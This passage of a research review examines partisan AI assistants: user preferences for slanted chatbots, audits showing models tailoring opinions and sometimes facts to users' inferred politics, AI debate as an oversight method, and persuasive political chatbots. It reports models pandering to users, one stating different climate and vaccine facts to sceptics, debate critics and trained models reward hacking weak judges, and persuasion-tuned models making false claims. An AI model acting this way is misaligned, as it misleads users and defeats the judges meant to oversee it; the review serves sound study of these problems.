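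Payment therefore discourages people from choosing a slanted assistant only if they believe that slant makes it less accurate. Heseltine and colleagues found a gap when participants were paid, which suggests that few thought they were giving up much accuracy. The gap doesn't show that they were right, or that they had no preference for answers they agreed with, since people may come to regard an answer they like as accurate. They may also have trusted whichever assistant confirmed their beliefs, as readers do in the reputation model of newspapers.

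A better test would have people predict each model's score, see the real scores and then choose again. If trust explains the party gap, the gap should shrink in the second choice.

### Paying for correct answers in surveys

Psychologists distinguish between two motives for processing political information. Pate and colleagues explain that people with an accuracy motive focus on the quality of an argument, while people with a directional motive interpret the argument to fit their earlier beliefs or their group's expectations. Paying people for correct answers strengthens the accuracy motive.

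Two studies offered some respondents money for correct answers to survey questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, such as whether the economy improved under a particular president. The gap between the parties narrowed in both *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (John Bullock and colleagues, 2015) and *You Cannot Be Serious* (Markus Prior and colleagues, 2015). Bullock and colleagues narrowed it further by also paying people who admitted that they did not know.

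Some partisans give their party's answer out of loyalty while knowing or suspecting that it is wrong, so polls about facts probably overstate the demand for assistants that would repeat those answers. A man who dislikes the mayor may tell a pollster that crime is soaring but still want the actual crime rate before he buys a house.

Most political questions carry no such stakes, though. Nobody pays a voter to know the national murder rate, and being wrong about it has almost no effect on him. Payment also closed only part of the gap. People who sincerely hold a false belief will choose an assistant that repeats it because they think it is accurate, and those who admitted that they did not know may accept whatever figure their assistant gives them.

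### A choice between a left and a right fact-checker

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots from the same model, GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other searched right-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect right-leaning principles. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, before and after discussing each one with a chatbot.

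In one experiment, 293 people chose between two chatbots after seeing examples of their sources, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left-leaning chatbot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates. Only 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Everyone received the same payment, so they earned nothing extra for choosing the more accurate chatbot.

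So more than a third of conservatives did not choose the chatbot that matched their politics. Some may have thought the other chatbot's list of outlets was more reliable, or recognized more of the names on it. Either way, conservatives cannot have been motivated only by wanting to hear their own side.

The experiment also comes close to the missing test of one model with two political outlooks. The left chatbot gave the correct verdict on 90–91% of false headlines and 88–91% of true ones. The right chatbot was correct on 85–91% of false headlines and 80–86% of true ones, so the two must have agreed on most headlines. A conservative who chose the matching chatbot got verdicts that were a few percentage points less accurate. But He and colleagues had told both chatbots to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible, which helped their accuracy. A partisan seller could easily leave that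 instruction out.

Once people were using a chatbot, its politics made little difference to how much it changed their trust in headlines. In a second experiment, 412 people used both chatbots in turn. A correct verdict raised trust in a true headline by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale and lowered trust in a false one by 0.78. Chatbots from the other side were about as effective at discrediting false headlines as chatbots from the user's own side. They were less effective only when confirming true headlines that were politically distant from the user.

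Wrong verdicts were persuasive too. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. When a chatbot called a false headline true, trust in the headline rose by 0.45 points. Participants mostly seem not to have noticed the mistakes, although each chatbot showed its sources and they could question it for as long as they liked. People who care about accuracy can't favor accurate assistants if they don't notice mistakes.

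### Answers without a brand

Brand names can affect how people judge an assistant's answers. The survey behind the death-penalty example at the start of this report avoided this by having respondents compare anonymised answers head to head, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected about 180,000 judgements from 10,007 Americans, covering 24 models and 30 political topics.

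*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven of them. Respondents saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, followed by those of Musk's xAI.

People preferred answers from their own side to those from the other side, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a slant, according to Free Systems. However, people may call an answer unslanted because they agree with it. The researchers partly addressed this by instructing models to be neutral, which changed the text itself. Respondents found the new answers less biased and of higher quality, and Republicans became modestly more interested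 in using the models.

A larger set of ratings produced slightly different results. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 divisive issues without knowing which model had written them. Some answers argued for one side, and others gave each side a short paragraph. Average approval was less than 10% lower for the balanced answers than for one-sided answers that took the participant's side. Approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% between opposing camps.

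Stray and colleagues found a small preference for agreement, while Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found a preference for neutrality. This may be partly because Stray and colleagues divided people by their position on each issue instead of by party, so a one-sided answer matched what the participant thought. A Republican who supports legal abortion, for example, may dislike an answer that leans Republican on that subject.

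A preference this small could still lead people to choose one assistant over another of equal price and quality. It would probably not keep many people using an assistant that was noticeably worse at the work they needed done.

Both studies deliberately used questions of value. For example, Stray and colleagues asked about support for carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. Someone who welcomes both sides of the argument on carbon taxes may still resent a temperature record that contradicts their views. Hall told Harrison that he and his colleagues planned to test questions where the facts are clear, and that people might see even a promise to "just tell you facts" as bias.

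### What people prefer during a conversation

Hall doubts that these ratings predict what people will use. In Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he suggests that people may want neutral answers on reflection, but enjoy a chatbot that agrees with them while they are talking to it. He cites research suggesting that people prefer personalised chatbots that share their political views, even though these leave them less informed. Survey raters see a finished answer from an unfamiliar assistant, whereas users at home may be angry about the news and may already have spent an hour with an assistant that remembers them.

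Several experiments with live conversations suggest that people prefer chatbots that agree with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), people talked for up to five minutes with a chatbot instructed to take a certain position, and agreement with their own opinion was central to which chatbots they preferred. The topics were debatable but not polarising, so the effect could differ for immigration or abortion. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a review of chatbot research, describes work in which people consistently trusted and preferred sycophantic chatbots over others. Those chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more than people judging the same situations did.

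However, people can also trust a chatbot that doesn't simply agree with them. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots that reinforced a participant's opinion, opposed it or gave both sides. Participants trusted the reinforcing and balanced chatbots more than the opposing ones. Yet they often credited the opposing chatbots with stronger reasoning, and some changed their minds after talking to them.

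That combination is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust is simply an estimate of quality. It may not reflect a taste for flattery either, because a person can admire an argument and still suspect that whoever makes it has left something out. In a market, the low trust may matter more than the admiration, because an assistant can change a user's mind only while he keeps using it, and a product that people trust less will lose customers even if it reasons better.

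As a remedy, Hall proposes that users choose a slant openly. An assistant would give a neutral answer first, then offer to analyse the question from, say, a libertarian or a progressive point of view. This would satisfy some of the demand for agreement without presenting the slanted answer as neutral. Hall built a rough prototype, but he does not know how often people would use this option or whether it would leave them better informed.

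### What a warning of bias does

If people ignore corrections from the other side's assistant, facts will spread less easily between the two camps even when both assistants are accurate. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how much an assistant's political reputation matters by changing only what people heard about it beforehand.

One study recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that immigrants take jobs from native workers. Each person discussed one such belief over three rounds with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. In the strongest version of this warning, they also read about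 the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw him pictured with a politician they were likely to oppose (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller effect (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). A milder warning reduced the effect by 23%. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%.

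The warned participants wrote more and argued more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret as a sign that the warning led people to defend their side. A more charitable reading is that participants questioned the advice because they had learned the adviser was biased, which is a good reason to question it. The effect persisted whether or not the mistaken belief suited the person's own party, which fits distrust of the source better than a wish to protect the party's beliefs.

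Even the strongest warning left nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect intact. But the warning was a single short message about a product on which many participants had no firm political opinion. Years of attacks on one assistant might reduce its persuasiveness more.

Grok may already be an example of an assistant that people judge by party. *@Grok Is This True?* reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans in which fact checks by Grok and Perplexity improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact checks do. But when participants knew that a check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded to it differently, which did not happen with Perplexity.

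### Which assistants each party uses

Usage data show some sorting by party, mostly among the smaller products. On X, people who asked Grok for fact checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. *Fact-check?* (2026) notes that users sometimes tag the assistant to mock whoever wrote the post, so some of these requests were not sincere questions. Both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans than on posts by Democrats, so Republicans weren't using Grok only against their opponents.

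ChatGPT's audience looks much more mixed. EMI, a survey company, found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had used it recently, though an undated vendor survey is weak evidence. *The Politics of AI* reports that, overall, a slightly larger share of Democrats than Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026 (30.1% against 25%). That difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for education, so it probably has little to do with politics.

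Companies' reputations are dividing faster. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. Yet reviewers keep finding that OpenAI's answers lean left. DiGiuseppe and Robison also mention a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organisers, which grew out of anger at political donations by AI companies and their executives.

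So people may choose an assistant based on what they think of its owner, even when its answers lean the other way. Grok is another example, because respondents who did not know the answers came from Grok thought they leaned left.

The assistants with the clearest partisan audiences have few users. In Ipsos (2026), a survey of 2,021 American adults in March, 31% had used ChatGPT in the past week and 21% had used Gemini, compared with 5% for Grok and 3% for Claude. A 20-point gap between the parties in choosing Grok or Claude would therefore affect few people.

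Many people use several assistants. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). The shares for individual products in Pew's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) add up to 116% of adults, so the average user must have tried more than two. Adults under 30 named an average of about 1.5 products and those aged 65 or over about 0.55, with non-users included in both averages.

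People who use several assistants may never put the same question to two of them. Someone might have Copilot at work, Meta AI in a messaging app and ChatGPT for everything else. Participants in Heseltine and colleagues' study mostly went back to the model they already liked. People who suspect bias may be even less inclined to compare answers. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, participants given the strongest warning were less willing to use AI again to challenge their own opinions.

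## Does one assistant state different facts to different users?

Even if everyone used the same assistant, they would share a set of facts only if it gave them all the same answers.

Users may tell an assistant their party or reveal it while complaining about the news. ChatGPT also remembers earlier chats, and users can describe themselves in custom instructions that apply to every new chat. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used both features to present ChatGPT with three invented users, two political and one neutral.

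Tests that use blank accounts miss differences in what an assistant tells different users. Suppose an assistant tells progressives it is 95% sure that an election was secure, conservatives 75%, and testers with blank accounts 85%. A rival that told everybody 85% would get the same score. Users would not notice the differences either because, as Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, they exist only between conversations.

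Timoneda's study is one of four audits from 2026 that kept the questions the same and varied the information the assistant had about the person asking. The others are *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel), *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues) and *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP).

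| Audit | Who asked | What revealed their politics | Systems | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Törnberg and Schimmel | The researchers | One sentence naming a party | Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Political attitudes |
| Bisbee and colleagues | An AI model playing five kinds of user | Long arguments about politics | GPT-4o and Grok | Political debates, then factual questions |
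| Timoneda | Scripted users | Opinions on the topic, given over several messages | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek | Contested issues and settled ones |
| CITP | 160 ChatGPT users | ChatGPT's memory of their own chats | ChatGPT | The 2026 midterm elections |

### How far opinions move

Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models the 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the asker was anonymous, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of questions. Adding the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before each question lowered that share to 14–43%, and a matching progressive sentence raised it to 85–93%.

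Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the models moved eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive. That ratio comes from measuring the distance between a model's answers and each party's. In the percentages above, the shift to the right is only about three or four times as large as the shift to the left. The leftward shift was smaller partly because the answers had so little room to move in that direction.

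The models may also have assumed that the anonymous asker was progressive. When the researchers asked them which answer the person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' favourite option 75% of the time for the anonymous asker, 87% for the progressive and 19% for the conservative. When asked to describe the anonymous asker, they nearly always suggested a researcher, a pollster or an academic. So the left lean that many tests have found may partly reflect the models' guess about who runs them.

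The conservative sentence could also work as an instruction to answer the way a conservative would, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. Their questions were about attitudes, so the audit shows that one model can give two users opposite opinions, but not whether it would give them different facts.

Timoneda avoided any hint of an instruction. In 7,500 conversations, a scripted user made small talk, shared opinions on a topic, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored each answer on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). GPT-5.5 answered almost everyone, and its average score ranged from 8.4 for strongly liberal users to 4.8 for strongly conservative ones.

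Other systems differed in which users they would answer. Gemma, an open model from Google, refused to take a position in all 900 of its answers on abortion. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but 3% of its answers to everyone else. Counting refusals as moderate answers would make both models look centrist, even though only Claude treated its users unequally.

### Whether the facts moved too

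Bisbee and colleagues' audit comes closest to testing the same fact on different users. They had a DeepSeek model play five people, from a far-right populist to a progressive activist, each in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic tone. Each person argued with the chatbot about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming an ideology. At the end of each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot the same factual questions.

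One question was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT said no outright in more than 85% of its replies to the centrist and the two liberals, but in only about 60–70% of those to the far-right user. Grok's share fell from about 75% for the liberals to 65% for the far-right user. The remaining replies typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. Most users therefore got the same fact, though some got it in a form that was easier to dismiss.

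ChatGPT and Grok stated the other facts more consistently. Asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no almost every time, and Grok said no in at least 85% of its replies to each of the five users. Both almost always attributed global warming to human activity.

The researchers also asked the chatbots to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and the ratings for the same claim differed modestly between users. Grok's average confidence that the 2020 election was secure was around 80 or higher for all five users, and its average confidence that vaccines don't cause autism was above 95. But a rating of 80 implies four times as much doubt as a rating of 95, so two people who are both told the election was secure may still form different beliefs.

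Recommendations differed far more. Grok made 95% of its recommendations of right-wing news outlets to the two conservative users and 81% of its recommendations of left-wing outlets to the two liberal ones. It recommended books by the economist Thomas Piketty only to the progressive, while ChatGPT made two-thirds of its recommendations of George Orwell to the far-right user. Even ChatGPT's restaurant tips varied with the user's politics, with 39% of its health-food suggestions going to the progressive. None of these recommendations contains a factual error, but users who follow the news recommendations will then get their facts from one-sided sources.

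The summary of *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's view in 60–90% of conversations. They did not necessarily endorse falsehoods that often, because the model playing the user determined when the chatbot had agreed, and many of the views that model defended were easy to accept. For example, the far-right user argued that people have a right to question official medical claims, which a chatbot can accept while still saying that vaccines are safe.

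Timoneda found one system that stated different facts to different users. On climate change, a score of 10 meant the system said that warming is serious and caused by humans. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral averaged at least 9.8 even when the user strongly doubted the science. Gemma also kept mostly to the evidence with sceptics, but took no position in nearly half of its replies to them.

Grok 4.3 averaged 9.6 for an anonymous user and 6.8 for a strong sceptic. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is, which is partly a matter of judgement. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics made a different factual claim, that the warming is mostly natural. This is the clearest example in any of the four audits of an assistant stating different facts to different users. Each time Grok was pressed for a direct answer, its average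 moved 0.85 points towards the scientific consensus.

Answers about vaccine safety showed a similar pattern, though only one AI judge scored them. Grok's answers averaged 7.0 for an anonymous user, 5.2 for a strong sceptic and 3.7 for a moderate one. If Grok had simply been agreeing with users, its answers to the strong sceptic should have scored lowest. The other five systems stayed much closer to the evidence, although Gemma took no position in 47% of its replies to strong sceptics.

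A climate change sceptic and a believer will probably hear the same thing about the climate if they both use GPT or both use Claude, but they may not if they both use Grok.

### What happened on real accounts

Simulated users state their politics more clearly than most people do. CITP therefore recruited 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races and tested their ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the 2026 midterms. A browser extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The questions included where the candidates stood on corruption, how tariffs had affected the country and whom to vote for.

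Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on. The ratings of an answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than the ratings of the two answers without memory did.

On average, memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. If the shift is equal for both parties, a Democrat and a Republican will get answers about 0.2 standard deviations apart, which is less than 0.2 points. A single reader could hardly notice that, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and a small shift towards their own party could recur in every political conversation they have.

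CITP traced the slant to emphasis. It found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources ChatGPT used, and ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. On tariffs, a difference in emphasis could mean that one user reads about prices first and another reads about factory jobs first. The judges did not check accuracy, so the audit can't show whether factual claims also changed.

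The results are preliminary. They may understate the effect of personal information, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and rough location even with memory off. But the effect may be smaller for typical users, since people who agree to install a researcher's extension may use ChatGPT more than most and have more stored in its memory.

Bisbee and colleagues also studied 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real users' chats with older OpenAI models. They counted partisan terms such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker" and scored each side of the conversation from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). When a user's score was one point higher, the chatbot's was on average 0.32 points higher. When they compared different conversations by the same person, the difference was 0.42 points.

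Like the newspapers Gentzkow and Shapiro studied, a chatbot can use different wording without stating different facts. When it repeats a user's term, it may only be staying on the subject.

### Why the audits disagree

The effects range from enormous in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit to barely detectable in CITP's. Much of this difference must come from how strongly users signal their politics. In Törnberg and Schimmel's audit, the user names a party and asks for an opinion in the same sentence. Bisbee and colleagues, whose users argue for many rounds, call their results an upper limit on what real people would experience. A real account may contain two years of recipes and work emails and very little about politics.

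The audits also got different results on sources, which differed sharply between users when Bisbee and colleagues asked chatbots to recommend news outlets, but hardly at all when CITP examined the sources behind answers about an election. There is more reason for recommendations to vary, because someone who asks what to read is partly asking for something they will like. The evidence for a claim about tariffs depends less on the reader's taste.

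The conflicting results on Grok are harder to explain. Grok stuck to the science on climate in *AI Pandering* but often abandoned it in Timoneda's audit. This could be because users in *AI Pandering* never argued about the climate, while Timoneda's users told Grok directly that they doubted the science. But users argued about vaccines in both studies, so the choice of topic cannot explain the results there. The wording may have mattered, since a yes-or-no question about whether vaccines do more harm than good leaves less room to hedge.

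The version of Grok probably also mattered. Bisbee and colleagues collected their data in January and February 2026, while Timoneda tested Grok 4.3 in July. Timoneda had also saved 250 conversations about abortion with Grok 3 from February. When Grok 3 took a position, it averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives, so it went along with both sides. Grok 4.3 averaged 4.4 for strong liberals and 0.8 for strong conservatives, so it went along with only the conservatives. If refusals count as 5, Grok's overall average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72, so reporting that average alone would have hidden the change.

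The difference between GPT-4o's hedging about the 2020 election and GPT-5.5's firmness on the climate may come from the subject rather than from any improvement in OpenAI's models. GPT-4o was firm on the climate too, and no audit tested GPT-5.5 on the election. Training data repeats the consensus on scientific questions many times, whereas a claim about voting leaves more room for phrases like "some people have raised concerns".

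Only CITP tested the product that consumers use. Timoneda tested GPT, Claude and Grok through APIs, which lack the consumer apps' standing instructions and memory. xAI's instructions for the Grok app could make it either firmer or less firm with sceptics than the API version.

### One flexible assistant or several partisan ones

If one assistant can suit both sides, companies have less reason to build separate ones. Törnberg and colleagues trained separate copies of a model on opposite audiences, then trained a single copy on both. Half of the simulated feedback followed Democrats' preferences and half followed Republicans', and every example stated the user's party. The model could then learn to adjust its answers to each user's party instead of changing them in the same way for everyone.

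Mistral learned, to some extent, to answer Democrats and Republicans differently. When the researchers asked it 160 new survey questions twice, once as a Democrat and once as a Republican, it chose different answers on about 19–24% of them. Qwen did so on only 3–4%, and GPT-OSS's results depended on how the researchers worded the instructions.

The main experiment showed the reverse, with separate copies of Qwen drifting furthest apart and separate copies of Mistral the least. Törnberg and colleagues take this as a hint that the two kinds of adaptation can replace each other. But they ran the experiment only once per model, and a pattern across two models could easily be a coincidence. The questions were again about attitudes.

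One assistant that tailors its opinions to each user could plausibly replace separate partisan assistants, and it seems easy to build. Hall's prototype for Free Systems used the same Gemini model for its neutral and ideological answers, changing only the prompt. A conservative whose ordinary assistant already frames issues the way he does has less reason to look for a conservative brand.

But an assistant needs information about its users before it can adapt to them, and someone who dislikes OpenAI will not spend months telling ChatGPT about his politics. A partisan assistant offers him a familiar outlook from the first question. An assistant can also be both partisan and adaptive. Grok is marketed on its politics, and the newest version tested adapts its answers on abortion much more to conservatives than to liberals. A user who picks it for its politics may then get answers that lean further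 toward his views.

Developers could limit the effect. Sarah Cen, who worked on a large study of chatbots' election answers, told Fortune (2025) that it could be better to begin with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there. Users on both sides would then at least start from the same text. But a company that depends on keeping people engaged may not want to stop personalizing its answers.

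Personalisation is least likely to replace a partisan product on questions of fact. Someone who believes that vaccines are dangerous can get sympathetic replies from a mainstream assistant, and perhaps a reading list that suits their views, but GPT-5.5 and Claude kept telling such users that vaccines are safe. If personalisation satisfies most people who only want a familiar tone, a larger share of the customers left for partisan sellers will want different facts. Those sellers would then have a stronger reason to provide those facts.

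## Does setting opposed models against each other bring out the facts?

If some partisan sellers supply different facts, users might still learn the truth by hearing the assistants argue. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers before a judge, who decides which is right. Researchers designed this procedure so that people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A voter who hears two confident accounts of a vaccine trial likewise has to judge claims from assistants that know more about the subject.

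### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei described the original game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards each model only for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the models should learn to be honest in order to win.

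Suppose one assistant says that a country had 20,000 murders last year and another says 17,000. No judge has time to read the records of 16,000 police departments. But the assistants can split the departments into halves and each give a murder count for both. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. They split that half again, and after 14 rounds they are arguing about a single department, whose record the judge can look up. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.

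The judge therefore has to check only one small step. In a debate with one statement, x, and one reply, y, the first debater can win on question q if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

where H is the judge's verdict and 1 means that the first debater wins. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". With perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of moves.

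Real debates need evidence that the judge can trust. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. The murder debate works only if the judge accepts the police record it ends with.

The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. An honest debater and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small program that could not see the whole image. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9% when the debaters chose the pixels. The liar could select pixels but not alter them, much as a slanted news story can select true facts. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time, so making debaters commit to a claim first helps.

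The judge must also be willing to change his mind. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds that misleading arguments can let a compelling lie win. In the original game, both models could give the same answer, but most later experiments assign one model the right answer and the other a wrong one. Partisan assistants would be free to agree on the murder count, but might have a reason to defend their own side's version.

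### From hidden texts to visible answers

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that in early experiments on questions about long texts, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In the paper's own experiments, debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. The paper also introduced a comparison called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer, sometimes a wrong one, while the judge asks questions. Debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4.

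In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results with AI debaters, again using hidden texts. Their non-expert human judges answered up to 88% of questions correctly, and making the debaters more persuasive increased accuracy. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when AI judges could see everything the debaters saw, they were not consistently more accurate with debate than when answering alone. Much of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters showing judges evidence the judges couldn't see. Voters may benefit in the same way, since they usually haven't looked up evidence such as a crime table, even though they could.

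Debate can help a judge that already sees the evidence, but it doesn't always. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved coding or logic problems, a second model, the critic, assessed the solutions, and a weaker model judged whether they were correct. In three of five pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score, an average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Extra rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect.

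Debate can also make training more reliable. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the model's best score from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in preliminary runs the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit its replies to 150 words.

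People can be swayed by similar tricks. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged detective puzzles. Argument style alone moved their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, whichever side was right.

### Debating claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on COVID-19, a politically contested subject. They recruited 68 people in the United States as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones.

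Each judge gave an initial verdict, questioned the AI over three rounds and then gave a final verdict. In the 448 debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, while in the 448 consultancies, one copy argued for a side chosen at random. The models had relevant sources to cite in both.

| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
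| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. Its final advantage over a single adviser was clear for mainstream judges, but the 4.7-point advantage for sceptics could be due to chance.

The comparison favors debate because the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The paper's figures imply that judges were right in 84% of sessions when the adviser defended the truth and in 37% when it defended a falsehood. Judges would therefore have done better with a single adviser than with a debate if the adviser took the true side more than about 70% of the time. The two partisan fact-checkers that He and colleagues built were right on 80–91% of headlines. If the claims were comparable, people would have done better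 on average with either of them than with a debate. Debate is more useful to someone who doesn't know whether an adviser is reliable.

Debate also helped less when judges were confident. Among judges who began with a wrong answer, it corrected 62% of those with low confidence but only 33% of those with high confidence.

The claims also didn't divide the two camps as sharply as one might expect, since both groups began with almost the same accuracy. For example, someone who believes in masks can easily be wrong about cloth masks. Claims that nearly all Democrats accept and nearly all Republicans reject would be a harder test.

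### Judges who start with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims that people would get wrong if they held a false general belief. For example, US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, but someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will probably think the policy concerned exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the claims, and about half the judges began with the false general belief.

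The share of judges with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. These percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, so the debate group had a net gain of 15 correct answers. That group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If some of its members guessed wrong at first and then guessed again, that would explain part of the improvement.

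Confident judges were right more often. Across the debate experiments, judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate in a group did not improve accuracy further.

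The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Someone can give up a mistaken idea about supersonic aircraft without siding with political opponents, but that may not be possible with a mistaken idea about election fraud.

### Models that argue for a political side

A partisan debater would also be meant to win votes. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the United States, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

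The models relied mainly on facts and evidence, but some of their claims were false. In all three countries, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, so a judge would have been wrong to assume that both sides were equally accurate. But Lin and colleagues had instructed the models to change people's votes, so the models' errors do not show how a conservative assistant would answer a plain question about the murder rate.

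Models can also become less accurate as they become more persuasive, whichever side they take. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27% more so. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also reduced accuracy.

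The most effective instruction was to provide as much information as possible. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in Science on the two studies, cites Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate that each checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points of attitude change. A single message could contain more than 20 claims. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News that a model that has to supply enough facts will eventually "run out of good ones". That explains the loss of accuracy without assuming that lies persuade better. Neither study found that they do, according to Science Media Centre Spain.

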